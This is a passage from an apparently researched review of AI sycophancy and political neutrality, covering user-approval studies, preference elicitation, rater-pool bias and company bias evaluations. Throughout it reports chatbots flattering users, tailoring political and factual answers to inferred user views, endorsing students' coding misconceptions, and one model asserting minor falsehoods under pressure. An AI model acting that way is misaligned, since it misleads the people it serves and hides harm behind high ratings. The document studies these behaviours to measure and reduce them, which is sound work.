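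The comments on well-liked balanced answers are better evidence that people value neutrality for its own sake, rather than just tolerating the other side's arguments. Two-thirds of commenters praised the even-handed presentation, and 40% praised the answer for staying impartial even where it conflicted with their own view. Only 10% mentioned that the answer agreed with them, compared with 36% for well-liked one-sided answers.

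### Noticing a slant towards one's own side

PARETO participants saw one answer at a time, which may have made one-sidedness harder to spot. In a 2025 study, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people to compare two answers and say which was more biased, or whether both or neither were biased, and then in which direction. They collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 political topics.

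Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' judgements matter most here because people who always mistook agreement for neutrality would not have noticed a slant towards their own side. But the researchers had told everyone to look for bias and showed them two answers side by side, and ordinary users get neither the instruction nor the comparison. Republicans also saw a stronger slant than Democrats, so people's own politics still affected what they noticed.

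The models differed considerably in slant. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17 towards Democratic views, and people perceived a slant on 27 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and people saw no slant on 21 topics.

Asking people for their impressions avoids having to decide in advance which arguments count as left-wing. *The Washington Post* had to decide this when it tested newer models in 2026. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* criticises the test for scoring scepticism about tariffs as left-leaning, although most Republicans shared that scepticism before Donald Trump. But people asked for their impressions may see a slant in a true statement. Hall acknowledges this, and the researchers mostly chose topics on which people disagree more about values than about facts.

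Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told the models to be neutral, and the new answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. On the death penalty, for example, a Google model's answer included strong arguments from both sides and pointed out that the states remain divided. People saw less slant in the neutral answers, rated their quality higher and were more likely to trust them. They also expressed modestly more interest in using the models, an increase the researchers highlight among Republicans.

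That increase is weaker evidence of a preference for neutrality than it appears. When a left-leaning model becomes neutral, its answers move closer to a typical Republican's views, so Republicans may have liked disagreeing with it less. Democrats' reactions are a stricter test, because a neutral answer supports their views less than a left-leaning one does.

In a later round of the research, which Hall describes in Free Systems, Democrats, Republicans and Independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers judged unslanted than to answers judged slanted in either direction. Partisans rated answers that leaned their way more highly than other people did, but they still preferred the unslanted ones. However, people who like an answer may also be more inclined to call it unslanted, so some answers that shared their views could have been counted as neutral and raised the average rating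 for neutral answers.

### Why conversation experiments look worse for balance

In PARETO, participants imagined that an AI had answered somebody else's question, so they had no argument of their own to defend. The balanced answer mentioned opposing views but never told participants they were wrong. A person can approve of a fair summary of a debate and still resent a chatbot that argues back and finds fault with their reasoning.

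The agreeing answers in PARETO were also less flattering than an agreeing chatbot, because they argued a case impersonally and didn't tell readers they had made a good point. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people's enjoyment depended mainly on this kind of validation. PARETO therefore measures how much appeal is lost when a balanced essay replaces a one-sided one, and more might be lost when it replaces a chatbot that praises the user's judgement.

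The wording of questions could matter too. Stray and colleagues found lower approval for answers to politically or emotionally charged questions, especially for default answers. Users who ask about their own grievances may well usually word their questions that way.

The format is probably not the whole explanation, though, because people in the small conversation experiment with opinionated chatbots reported no less trust in the balanced chatbot than in the reinforcing one. Much of the apparent conflict between the two kinds of study may come from differences in which answers they compared. Rathje and colleagues compared answers that agreed with people to answers that opposed them, and both kinds of study find a large difference between those.

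Neither PARETO nor the slant study asked people beforehand whether they wanted neutral answers, so neither can show whether the people who favoured balanced answers would have asked for them.

### How a small loss could still move a market

Because participants rated answers without choosing between them, an average loss of 0.06 could mean very different things for a company that offers a balanced chatbot. Suppose 24% of people rated the agreeing answer one step (0.25) higher than the balanced one, and the rest rated them equally. The average difference would be 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06. It would also be 0.06 if 40% rated the agreeing answer one step higher, 16% rated the balanced one one step higher, and 44% rated them equally. Or 6% might strongly approve of the agreeing answer and strongly disapprove of the balanced one, while everyone else rated them equally.

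Almost everyone may slightly prefer agreement, but too slightly for most of them to choose a different rating. In that case, nearly all of them would switch to a chatbot that agreed with them if switching took no effort and nothing else mattered. PARETO cannot distinguish these cases, because no participant rated both a balanced and an agreeing answer on the same issue.

Stray and colleagues are optimistic that balanced models could attract many users. In their data, people who approved of an answer also tended to say they trusted the AI and would use it again. But people were only predicting their future use, and they had not been offered a rival AI.

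People use the same chatbot for recipes, work and homework, so they would have to care a lot about its politics to switch to a worse one. Openly political rivals exist, but Brookings found that recent models promoted on conservative social media performed unevenly. A rival of equal quality would be a more serious threat.

Taking a side would also put off people who support the other one. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who received a strong warning that a chatbot was biased against their party became less willing to let AI challenge their political views again (*d* = −0.20). Their general trust in chatbots fell by half as much (*d* = −0.10).

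PARETO's averages give a rough idea of the incentives. Imagine a company whose users are evenly divided between the two sides:

| What the company offers | Average approval |
|---|---|
| The same one-sided answer for everyone | 0.61 |
| The same balanced answer for everyone | about 0.69 |
| Whichever one-sided answer each user agrees with | about 0.75 |

A company that gives everyone the same answer does best with a balanced one, but if it can tell its users apart, it does even better by agreeing with each of them. Both sides would then approve about equally, and more strongly than they approve of the balanced answer, even though nobody had received one. Stray's definition excludes this case only because it requires both sides to judge the same text. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that personalisation could create echo chambers, particularly if companies instruct models to provide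 whatever users "like".

News markets have shifted from partisan towards neutral coverage and partly back again. According to Free Systems, almost 90% of the urban American dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised a party connection. In the twentieth century, as printing became cheaper and journalism more professional, newspapers also began to compete on neutral facts. Cable television, talk radio and the internet later helped to bring partisan news back. These shifts suggest that technology and business conditions can shape the news as much as readers' taste for agreement does. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can write a different answer for each user at almost no extra cost. Even a preference too weak to make people change chatbots could therefore influence what their current one tells them.

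## Whether developers should follow what users say or what they choose

A company that knows its users' views would win more approval by agreeing with each user than by giving everyone a balanced answer. One view is that it should agree with them, because users know what they like. Another is that it should give them the unbiased answers they ask for. Neither what users say nor what they choose is a reliable guide by itself. Choices deserve more weight when people understood what they were choosing and could see the results, but users of chatbots that agree with them often lack both kinds of knowledge.

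### The case for each

One reason to follow users' choices is that the woman in the gun-law example gives up nothing by asking for an unbiased answer, so her request is weaker evidence of what she wants than the answer she chooses. She also knows things about her own life that a developer doesn't, such as whether she needs an argument this evening or some encouragement. A company is being paternalistic if it overrides her choice for her own good because it thinks she ought to like balanced answers more than she does.

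Giving a thumbs-up takes almost as little effort as answering a survey question, and developers have far more records of clicks than of choices that demand more of users, such as paying to get GPT-4o back.

Whether the company is being paternalistic by giving a user a balanced answer depends on what she believed when she chose the one arguing for stricter laws. If she thought it was neutral, a balanced answer gives her what she asked for. If she knew it was one-sided and wanted it anyway, paternalism is a serious objection. The political experiments suggest that people often mistake one-sided answers for neutral ones, but they don't show how many people do this and how many knowingly choose one-sided answers.

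Sharma and colleagues try to avoid paternalism by judging a conversation against the user's own values. In their view, a chatbot harms her if it leaves her with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really hers, or with actions that go against her values. A chatbot that talked her into a worthy opinion could therefore harm her as much as one that flattered her. They don't think taking advice is harmful in itself, and they acknowledge that users may rate such conversations highly because they sincerely want someone else to decide.

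### Why more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a company can harm people by following their choices even if it only wants to make them happy. They compare the company to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could reasonably conclude that the guest loves chips and bring more, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad instead, bringing more would probably have been right, even though the guest's behaviour was the same.

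Their model divides a user of an online platform into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The thoughtful self looks ahead, and the model treats its wishes as what the user really wants. When a post or video appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stop.

Four numbers determine what happens. An item is worth *v* on average while the thoughtful self is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth *W* if she spent it on something else. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability *q*. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*. If she uses the platform at all, then

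average items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the part of the session she wanted. The second covers the part after she has had enough, which adds to her use but reduces her benefit. If the total benefit would be negative, the thoughtful self stays away from the platform.

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8:

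| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Average items viewed | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the average session from five items to six and reduces her benefit by 40%. The company could also have reached six items by holding her real interest for longer, with *q* at about 0.83, which would have raised her benefit to 3. An A/B test that measured only session length would give the same result for both changes. If the company kept raising *p*, her use would climb steadily until she suddenly quit.

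Content that is hard to put down can still be good for people. Suppose each item also becomes more valuable as *p* rises, so that *v* is 1.5 + *p*. The benefit then grows at first and peaks at about 4, when she views roughly six items. Her use keeps rising to nearly 12 items, by which point the benefit has fallen to zero. Similarly, a little friendliness might make a chatbot more useful, while a lot might mainly prolong the conversation.

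Kleinberg and colleagues had feeds of posts and videos in mind, whereas a chatbot user has to think of something to say next. Their model also assumes that the user's thoughtful self knows how much the platform benefits her, so she eventually leaves if the benefit is too small. Someone who mistakes flattery for good judgement doesn't know this and has no reason to leave. The model is therefore a better description of users who regret liking agreeable answers than of users who mistake those answers for neutral ones. With the second group, the company might never see the sudden drop in use that would warn it of a problem.

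### Ranking posts by what people say they want

Researchers have used Twitter to directly compare following people's behaviour with asking them what they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted what people would engage with, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

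The algorithm's tweets were angrier than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). People said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall (0.06), but wanted its *political* tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a company that followed behaviour would have shown people more of the political tweets they said they didn't want.

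The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each person most wanted. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's timeline. But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

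This casts doubt on the idea that people favour their own side only on impulse. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preferences reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group, and suggest that political loyalty may be more deliberate. If so, asking people to reflect won't necessarily make them want balance.

The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them for engagement, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties by favouring less hostile tweets, the timeline became much less hostile to the other side without showing people more tweets from their own, which using preferences alone had not achieved.

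The "stated preference" in Milli and colleagues' study is also closer to an approval rating, because people gave it after reading a particular tweet. Someone can want fair political coverage and still reject every rude tweet from the other side. The study doesn't show what would happen if a platform followed people's general wish for fair coverage.

### Written instructions or past choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* compared how well people's written instructions and their past choices help an AI act for them. In early 2026, 296 participants made 13 choices between lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Later they made 13 new choices. The analysis covers 267 participants, mainly because the researchers excluded people who had pasted text into their instructions.

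An AI given no information about a person predicted 65% of their new choices correctly. It predicted 71% when given the person's written instructions and 74% when given their 13 past choices. Two well-selected past choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the instructions.

Much of the difference came from how people wrote their instructions. When Claude turned the same past choices into written instructions, an AI following them was right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. Words could therefore convey preferences almost as well as choices did, but most people didn't manage to put theirs into words. Results also varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46%, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

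Participants also chose whether an AI given their instructions or one given their past choices should act for them. Most (82%) picked the one they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they were poor at predicting this. Among participants for whom one AI was more accurate, only 56% picked it, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A chatbot setting that let users choose between "follow my instructions" and "learn from what I do" might therefore leave many with the worse option.

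The result supports following choices less strongly than it first appears to, because "accurate" here meant matching a person's later choices. That measure assumes people choose what they really want, which is the point in dispute. The assumption is reasonable for lotteries with clearly stated odds. But if the woman keeps choosing answers that agree with her because she thinks they are neutral, an AI that learns from her choices will predict her next choice very well and repeat her mistake.

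When the researchers gave models both a user's written instructions and a record of the user's choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. The researchers think the models differ because the two companies train them differently.

### What happens to people who get agreement

Developers have less reason to follow a user's choice if it harms her, especially if she can't tell. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, a small study, 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning each tried to repair two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that agreed with their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. With the correcting chatbot, they closed 49% of the gap between the faulty program's performance and its performance with every planted error fixed, compared with 5% with the agreeing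 one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

The students nevertheless rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They noticed some difference, feeling that the correcting chatbot gave them more alternative ideas and that they had improved the program more with it. But several blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the work with the agreeing chatbot had gone badly because their own questions were uninformed. A developer who saw only the ratings could hardly have told which chatbot had helped.

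The gap is probably exaggerated. The researchers used the solutions to identify each student's likely misconceptions and passed these to the chatbots, so the correcting one had more information than an ordinary chatbot would. They also encouraged students to begin with their own theories, which gave the agreeing chatbot plenty of mistakes to endorse. The students never chose between the chatbots, so although the experiment shows that ratings can fail to reflect harm, it doesn't show that people prefer the harmful option.

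Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result with 1,510 Americans. Each person faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning, then decided without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

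The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic: 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the decisions of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth. It also made answers somewhat more accurate on questions that had a correct one. The more sycophantic chatbot, for which the figure was 77%, did not detectably narrow or widen the gap. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

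Conlon and Schwardmann think the advice helped because it contained useful information despite its slant, and because people who are used to chatbots allow for some flattery. The narrowing was smaller among people who used AI less than once a week, which fits the second explanation.

Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though this last difference was only marginally significant. In this experiment, a company that followed users' choices would have moved towards the less sycophantic, more helpful chatbot, if it moved at all. The underlying model mattered more, and people were about 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o.

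These findings are compatible with those on the students. Conlon and Schwardmann compared sycophantic advice with no advice, and none of their chatbots was more critical than an ordinary one. A chatbot that agrees with users can be better than no advice and still much worse than one that corrects their mistakes. Conlon and Schwardmann also warn that sycophancy may do more harm in politics and personal conflict, where people's identities are at stake. Their 30 tasks included dividing training hours between two horses and forecasting a company's earnings, and few people have much of their identity invested in either.

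### Different amounts of agreement for different people

Some researchers doubt that there is one right amount of agreement. In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne describes a project by Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, who work with Sinan Aral at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Raux and Zuo distinguish *numerical* sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer from the facts towards the user's belief, from *verbal* sycophancy, which consists of flattery, reassurance and tone. They suggest that a nervous new employee might benefit from more encouragement, while an experienced manager might prefer none.

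The group plans to measure both kinds in leading models, vary them in experiments and see how they affect people's decisions, but it has not yet published results. Its distinction is already useful because it separates a preference developers can easily satisfy from one they should be wary of. A chatbot can encourage a user who likes encouragement without changing any facts, but a user who wants accurate figures doesn't benefit if the chatbot adjusts them towards her guess.

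Raux compares the chatbot to a friend, whose advice people may accept more readily when it's given kindly. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a similar effect and found no sign that extra supporting arguments made opposing arguments or facts more persuasive. Their analysis doesn't rule out Raux's idea, because it was correlational and supporting arguments aren't the same as a kind tone.

Tailoring agreement to each user also carries a risk for beginners, who may need encouragement most but are least able to notice when it comes with a wrong answer. The students with the faulty programs were in this position. A company that decided how much to agree with each user based on how satisfied they said they were could end up agreeing most with the people whom agreement harmed most.

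### An open choice of political leaning

Andrew Hall, a political scientist who worked on the large study of perceived slant, would let people have slanted answers if they choose them openly. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he objects to chatbots that quietly infer a user's politics and adapt their answers to match. Someone asking about medical care for transgender minors might receive the best case for the view she already holds, find it convincing and never learn that there was another version of the answer. People who ask political questions may also be undecided, angry or just testing the chatbot, so it could easily misjudge what they want.

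Hall built a prototype that first gives a neutral answer and then offers a menu of political perspectives. He also sketches a chatbot that shows two perspectives side by side and another that asks users to pick a perspective before they begin. He acknowledges that few people might open the menu, that two answers take longer to read, and that someone who picked a perspective months ago may forget it is still on. He discloses consulting income from Meta, which develops AI models, and from a16z crypto.

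An open menu would directly address mistaken neutrality. If the woman selects "the case for stricter gun laws", she knows what she is getting, and her choice is much better evidence of what she wants than a thumbs-up on an unlabelled answer. The menu would also weaken the paternalism objection, since the company would no longer be withholding one-sided answers from people who want them.

Hall himself raises the danger that people would choose their own side and stop hearing the other. The Twitter experiment gives some support to this concern, because the timeline people said they wanted contained fewer tweets from their opponents.

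The best evidence comes from *News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), which reports large field experiments with a news app that let users adjust features of an article, such as its complexity and how much opinion it contained. Most users wanted more facts and less opinion, and this preference lasted, though a significant fraction wanted news that matched their politics. Customisation brought what people read closer to their stated preferences and made them more satisfied with their news.

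So an open choice need not lead most people into an echo chamber, and it can help them get the neutral information they say in surveys that they want. The reply is weaker for the minority who want their own side. The app changed only how it presented an event, so its settings didn't let users avoid the event itself, but a chatbot with a political perspective could leave out inconvenient facts. Hall's prototype limits this risk by showing the neutral answer first, although users who know a more agreeable answer is coming may skip the neutral one.

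## Telling agreement from quality in evaluations and training

Before a developer can show users a neutral answer, it has to know which answer is neutral. Ratings alone are a poor guide, because an answer can score well for its quality or for matching the views of most raters.

### The mix of raters can decide the winner

In PARETO, where people on both sides of an issue rated the same answers, the liberal answer earned an average approval of 0.75 from liberals and 0.47 from conservatives. The balanced answer earned 0.69 and 0.68. If a developer averages everyone's ratings, the winner depends on who did the rating:

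| Share of liberal raters | Liberal answer | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.610 | 0.685 |
| 60% | 0.638 | 0.686 |
| 78% | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| 90% | 0.722 | 0.689 |
| 100% | 0.750 | 0.690 |

The balanced answer scores 0.06 lower than the other answer with each liberal rater and 0.21 higher with each conservative one. If *p* is the liberal share of raters, the two answers tie when 0.06*p* = 0.21(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.21 / 0.27, or about 78%. The last row shows the extreme case, a model tuned to a single liberal user, with no conservative ratings.

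Training could start to favour the liberal answer at a much lower share of liberal raters. The table shows average approval, but preference data usually record only which of two answers a rater picked, not how strongly they preferred it. Suppose every liberal slightly prefers the liberal answer and every conservative strongly prefers the balanced one. If 60% of raters are liberal, the liberal answer wins 60% of the comparisons even though its average approval is lower. It would win most comparisons once liberals made up more than 50% of raters, rather than 78%.

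Rater pools can easily become politically unbalanced by accident. Stray and colleagues noticed in pilot studies that their participants leaned liberal, so they set quotas for the main study. The liberal and moderate places filled within days. To find enough conservatives, the researchers relaunched the survey for them alone and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00.

### What each remedy catches

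The most direct remedy is to record each rater's position, average the scores from each side separately and weight the two averages equally. The liberal answer then scores 0.61 and the balanced one 0.685, whatever the proportion of raters on each side. The position recorded has to be the rater's view on the specific issue, because party is only a rough guide to it. Most PARETO participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions on the four issues they saw, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty only loosely followed the left–right divide.

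This adjustment exposes an answer that one side likes and the other doesn't. It can't expose a chatbot that agrees with each user separately, unless the developer shows each side the answers the other side received. Equal weighting also can't show which answer is true, because a side that is wrong about a fact marks down the correct answer.

Recruiting equal numbers from each side, or pooling feedback across political lines, has a similar effect on the averages and the same blind spot.

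Adding "Was it fair?" to the questionnaire is of limited help, because PARETO participants' ratings of fairness, bias and approval rose and fell together, much as ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness do in older research on news. Ratings of "This AI response is biased against my view" correlated least with the others, but the wording may explain this, since it was the only statement where agreeing meant disapproving, and reversed wording takes more effort to process. If liking an answer raises every rating, averaging them removes careless errors but keeps the effect of liking. A question with a checkable answer, such as whether the text mentioned a particular argument, would be less affected.

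Developers can also test accuracy under pushback and report it separately from approval. Naveed and Fain's chatbots differed greatly under pushback but hardly at all on neutral questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows a milder contrast. Mythos 5.1 had a higher net score on factual questions than every earlier Claude model except Mythos 5, but it was less honest under pressure than recent models, more often following instructions to assert minor falsehoods. The pressure came from system prompts, not users, but a single accuracy score would still have hidden the difference. These tests need questions with a right answer, so they can't show whether a chatbot flatters people about how strict gun laws should be.

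Asking raters again after a delay can reveal regretted liking, for instance when someone has followed the advice and seen how it turned out. It is less useful for detecting mistaken neutrality. The woman who took a one-sided answer on gun laws for a neutral one may still not notice her mistake unless researchers also show her what the chatbot told someone with the opposite view. Follow-up surveys also lose participants, and the people who have stopped using the chatbot may be the ones with the most regrets.

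### Matched prompts from opposite sides

Some tests avoid the problem of raters' opinions by not asking users for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. It also recorded refusals and whether each response acknowledged opposing views.

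Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. These scores aren't fully comparable, because the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

Anthropic later reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October 2026 it reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site could not find how many pairs Anthropic had used for the new score, which model had graded them or the margin of error. It ran its own 36 pairs through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge from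 another company found the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That is too few pairs to check a 99% score, since a model with a true rate of 90% could get all 36 right by luck.

A chatbot can score highly on this test and still be sycophantic, because one that wrote an equally glowing case for whatever each user believed would count as perfectly even-handed. The separate count of responses that acknowledge opposing views is better at detecting sycophancy, and the results there were much lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1 and 35% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures are also hard to interpret, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay may reasonably not want counterarguments.

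OpenAI's test is closer to measuring political agreement. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, made up of 100 topics that each appear in five versions, from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults:

- amplifying the user's political slant
- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
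- covering one side more than the other without a request to do so
- refusing without a valid reason

On a bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. They did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but worse on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal questions biased their answers the most.

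OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

Meta has also published an evaluation, for Llama 4. Stray and colleagues criticise all three companies' tests for using opaque methods, considering only the American left–right divide, leaving out human evaluations and not rigorously defining terms such as "balance", "bias" and "neutral". *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* (Edwards, 2025) also points out that OpenAI never defines bias. The charge of opacity is a little harsh on Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions, and the five faults OpenAI tests for do serve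 as a working definition of bias.

Relying on AI graders is a more lasting problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of response pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. High agreement shows that graders apply a standard consistently, but they could all be applying the wrong one. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two AI graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Whether such a pair is even-handed depends on the definition, so a better grader would not settle the disagreement.

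Companies also have a political reason to publish good scores. In July 2025 the White House issued an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. Stray and colleagues describe the companies' tuning for neutrality as a reaction to the order, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting its neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". However, Anthropic had been publishing assessments of political bias since February 2025, before the order. Hagendorff, a researcher quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*, disputes that left-leaning models need correcting and argues that treating their leanings as a risk works against AI alignment.

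### Scripted users who differ only in their politics

Researchers can use matched prompts to test whether a chatbot changes its answer to suit the person, keeping the question the same and varying who seems to be asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) did this in 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. Each scripted user revealed a view over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

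| System | Answers that took no position | Range of average scores across user groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | few answers to score |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none |

When a system took a position, it tended to move towards the user's view. GPT did this most openly, telling liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offering conservatives a compromise. Claude took a position far more often with strongly conservative users (35% of answers) than with everyone else (3%), although some of those conservatives got a liberal answer.

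Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it describes both sides without endorsing either. PARETO participants on both sides approved of similar answers, so a high refusal rate isn't necessarily a fault. Gemma, which refused every time, began with long accounts of both positions. The scores of systems that rarely took a position are also based on few answers.

The same systems behaved differently when less was at stake or the facts were settled. All six moved strongly towards the user's taste when asked about pineapple on pizza. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral told sceptics almost exactly what they told people who accepted the science. But Grok averaged 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing and 6.78 with strong sceptics, on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. All six condemned Nazism even to a user who sympathised with it. Timoneda concludes that the systems'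 restraint when asked about abortion is a matter of policy, since all of them can adapt to the user.

Two findings show how an ordinary test could miss agreement with the user. DeepSeek and Mistral mostly declined to answer the direct question about abortion, but their replies had already leaned towards the user during the earlier part of the conversation, when users were describing their views. An average score can also stay near the middle while the treatment of particular users changes. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. But when they took a position with strongly liberal users, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 and Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7.

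The two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the systems tested. The main results hold with either judge alone. A human coder scored a sample of 700 and came within one point of the judges' scores 78% of the time.

A second audit found chatbots agreeing with users on factual matters as well. In *AI Pandering* (2026), AI-driven personas talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the persona's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. This is compatible with Timoneda's results on climate change, because a chatbot can state the scientific consensus to everyone but express less confidence in it to a sceptic. A test that scores only the position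 taken would probably not detect that difference.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond partisan leaning* that simulated personas may introduce artificial framing effects. Few real users lay out their views in stages and then demand a direct answer three times. Tests without personas avoid this problem, but they can't detect a chatbot that adapts to the user. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports one such test, in which six models wrote some 148,000 texts on 107 issues in Swedish politics. No model clearly favoured a party, though Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced. The tests differ in country, topic and task, but a model can evidently appear neutral when it knows nothing about the user and still shift towards the views of a user whose politics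 it can infer.

### What published guidelines say about agreement

The Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for its models, discourages sycophancy and includes the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". Under OpenAI's bias evaluation, a model may mirror the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same whatever the slant of the question. This resembles Raux and Zuo's distinction between verbal and numerical sycophancy.

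Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If someone asks for the best case for a view, Claude should usually provide it, in terms that people who hold the view would recognise. Anthropic also trains its models towards written character traits, which it calls experimental. One is that it is not the model's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". That should discourage lecturing, but a model that took it too far might leave out evidence the user wouldn't like. Anthropic also asks for accurate and comprehensive facts, which should limit this risk.

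Timoneda points out that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's account of even-handedness specifies how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. A company could therefore follow its own published rules on neutrality and still have a chatbot that tells liberals and conservatives different things.

### Contrarian models and false balance

Developers can also overcorrect. Suppose users are right in 80% of the factual claims they make. A chatbot that always agrees with them is right 80% of the time, and one that always disagrees is right 20% of the time. But on a test made up entirely of users' mistakes, the first scores 0% and the second 100%. Training a chatbot on that test alone would reward it for always disagreeing. The test also needs to include users who are right, and users who push back because the chatbot has made a real error.

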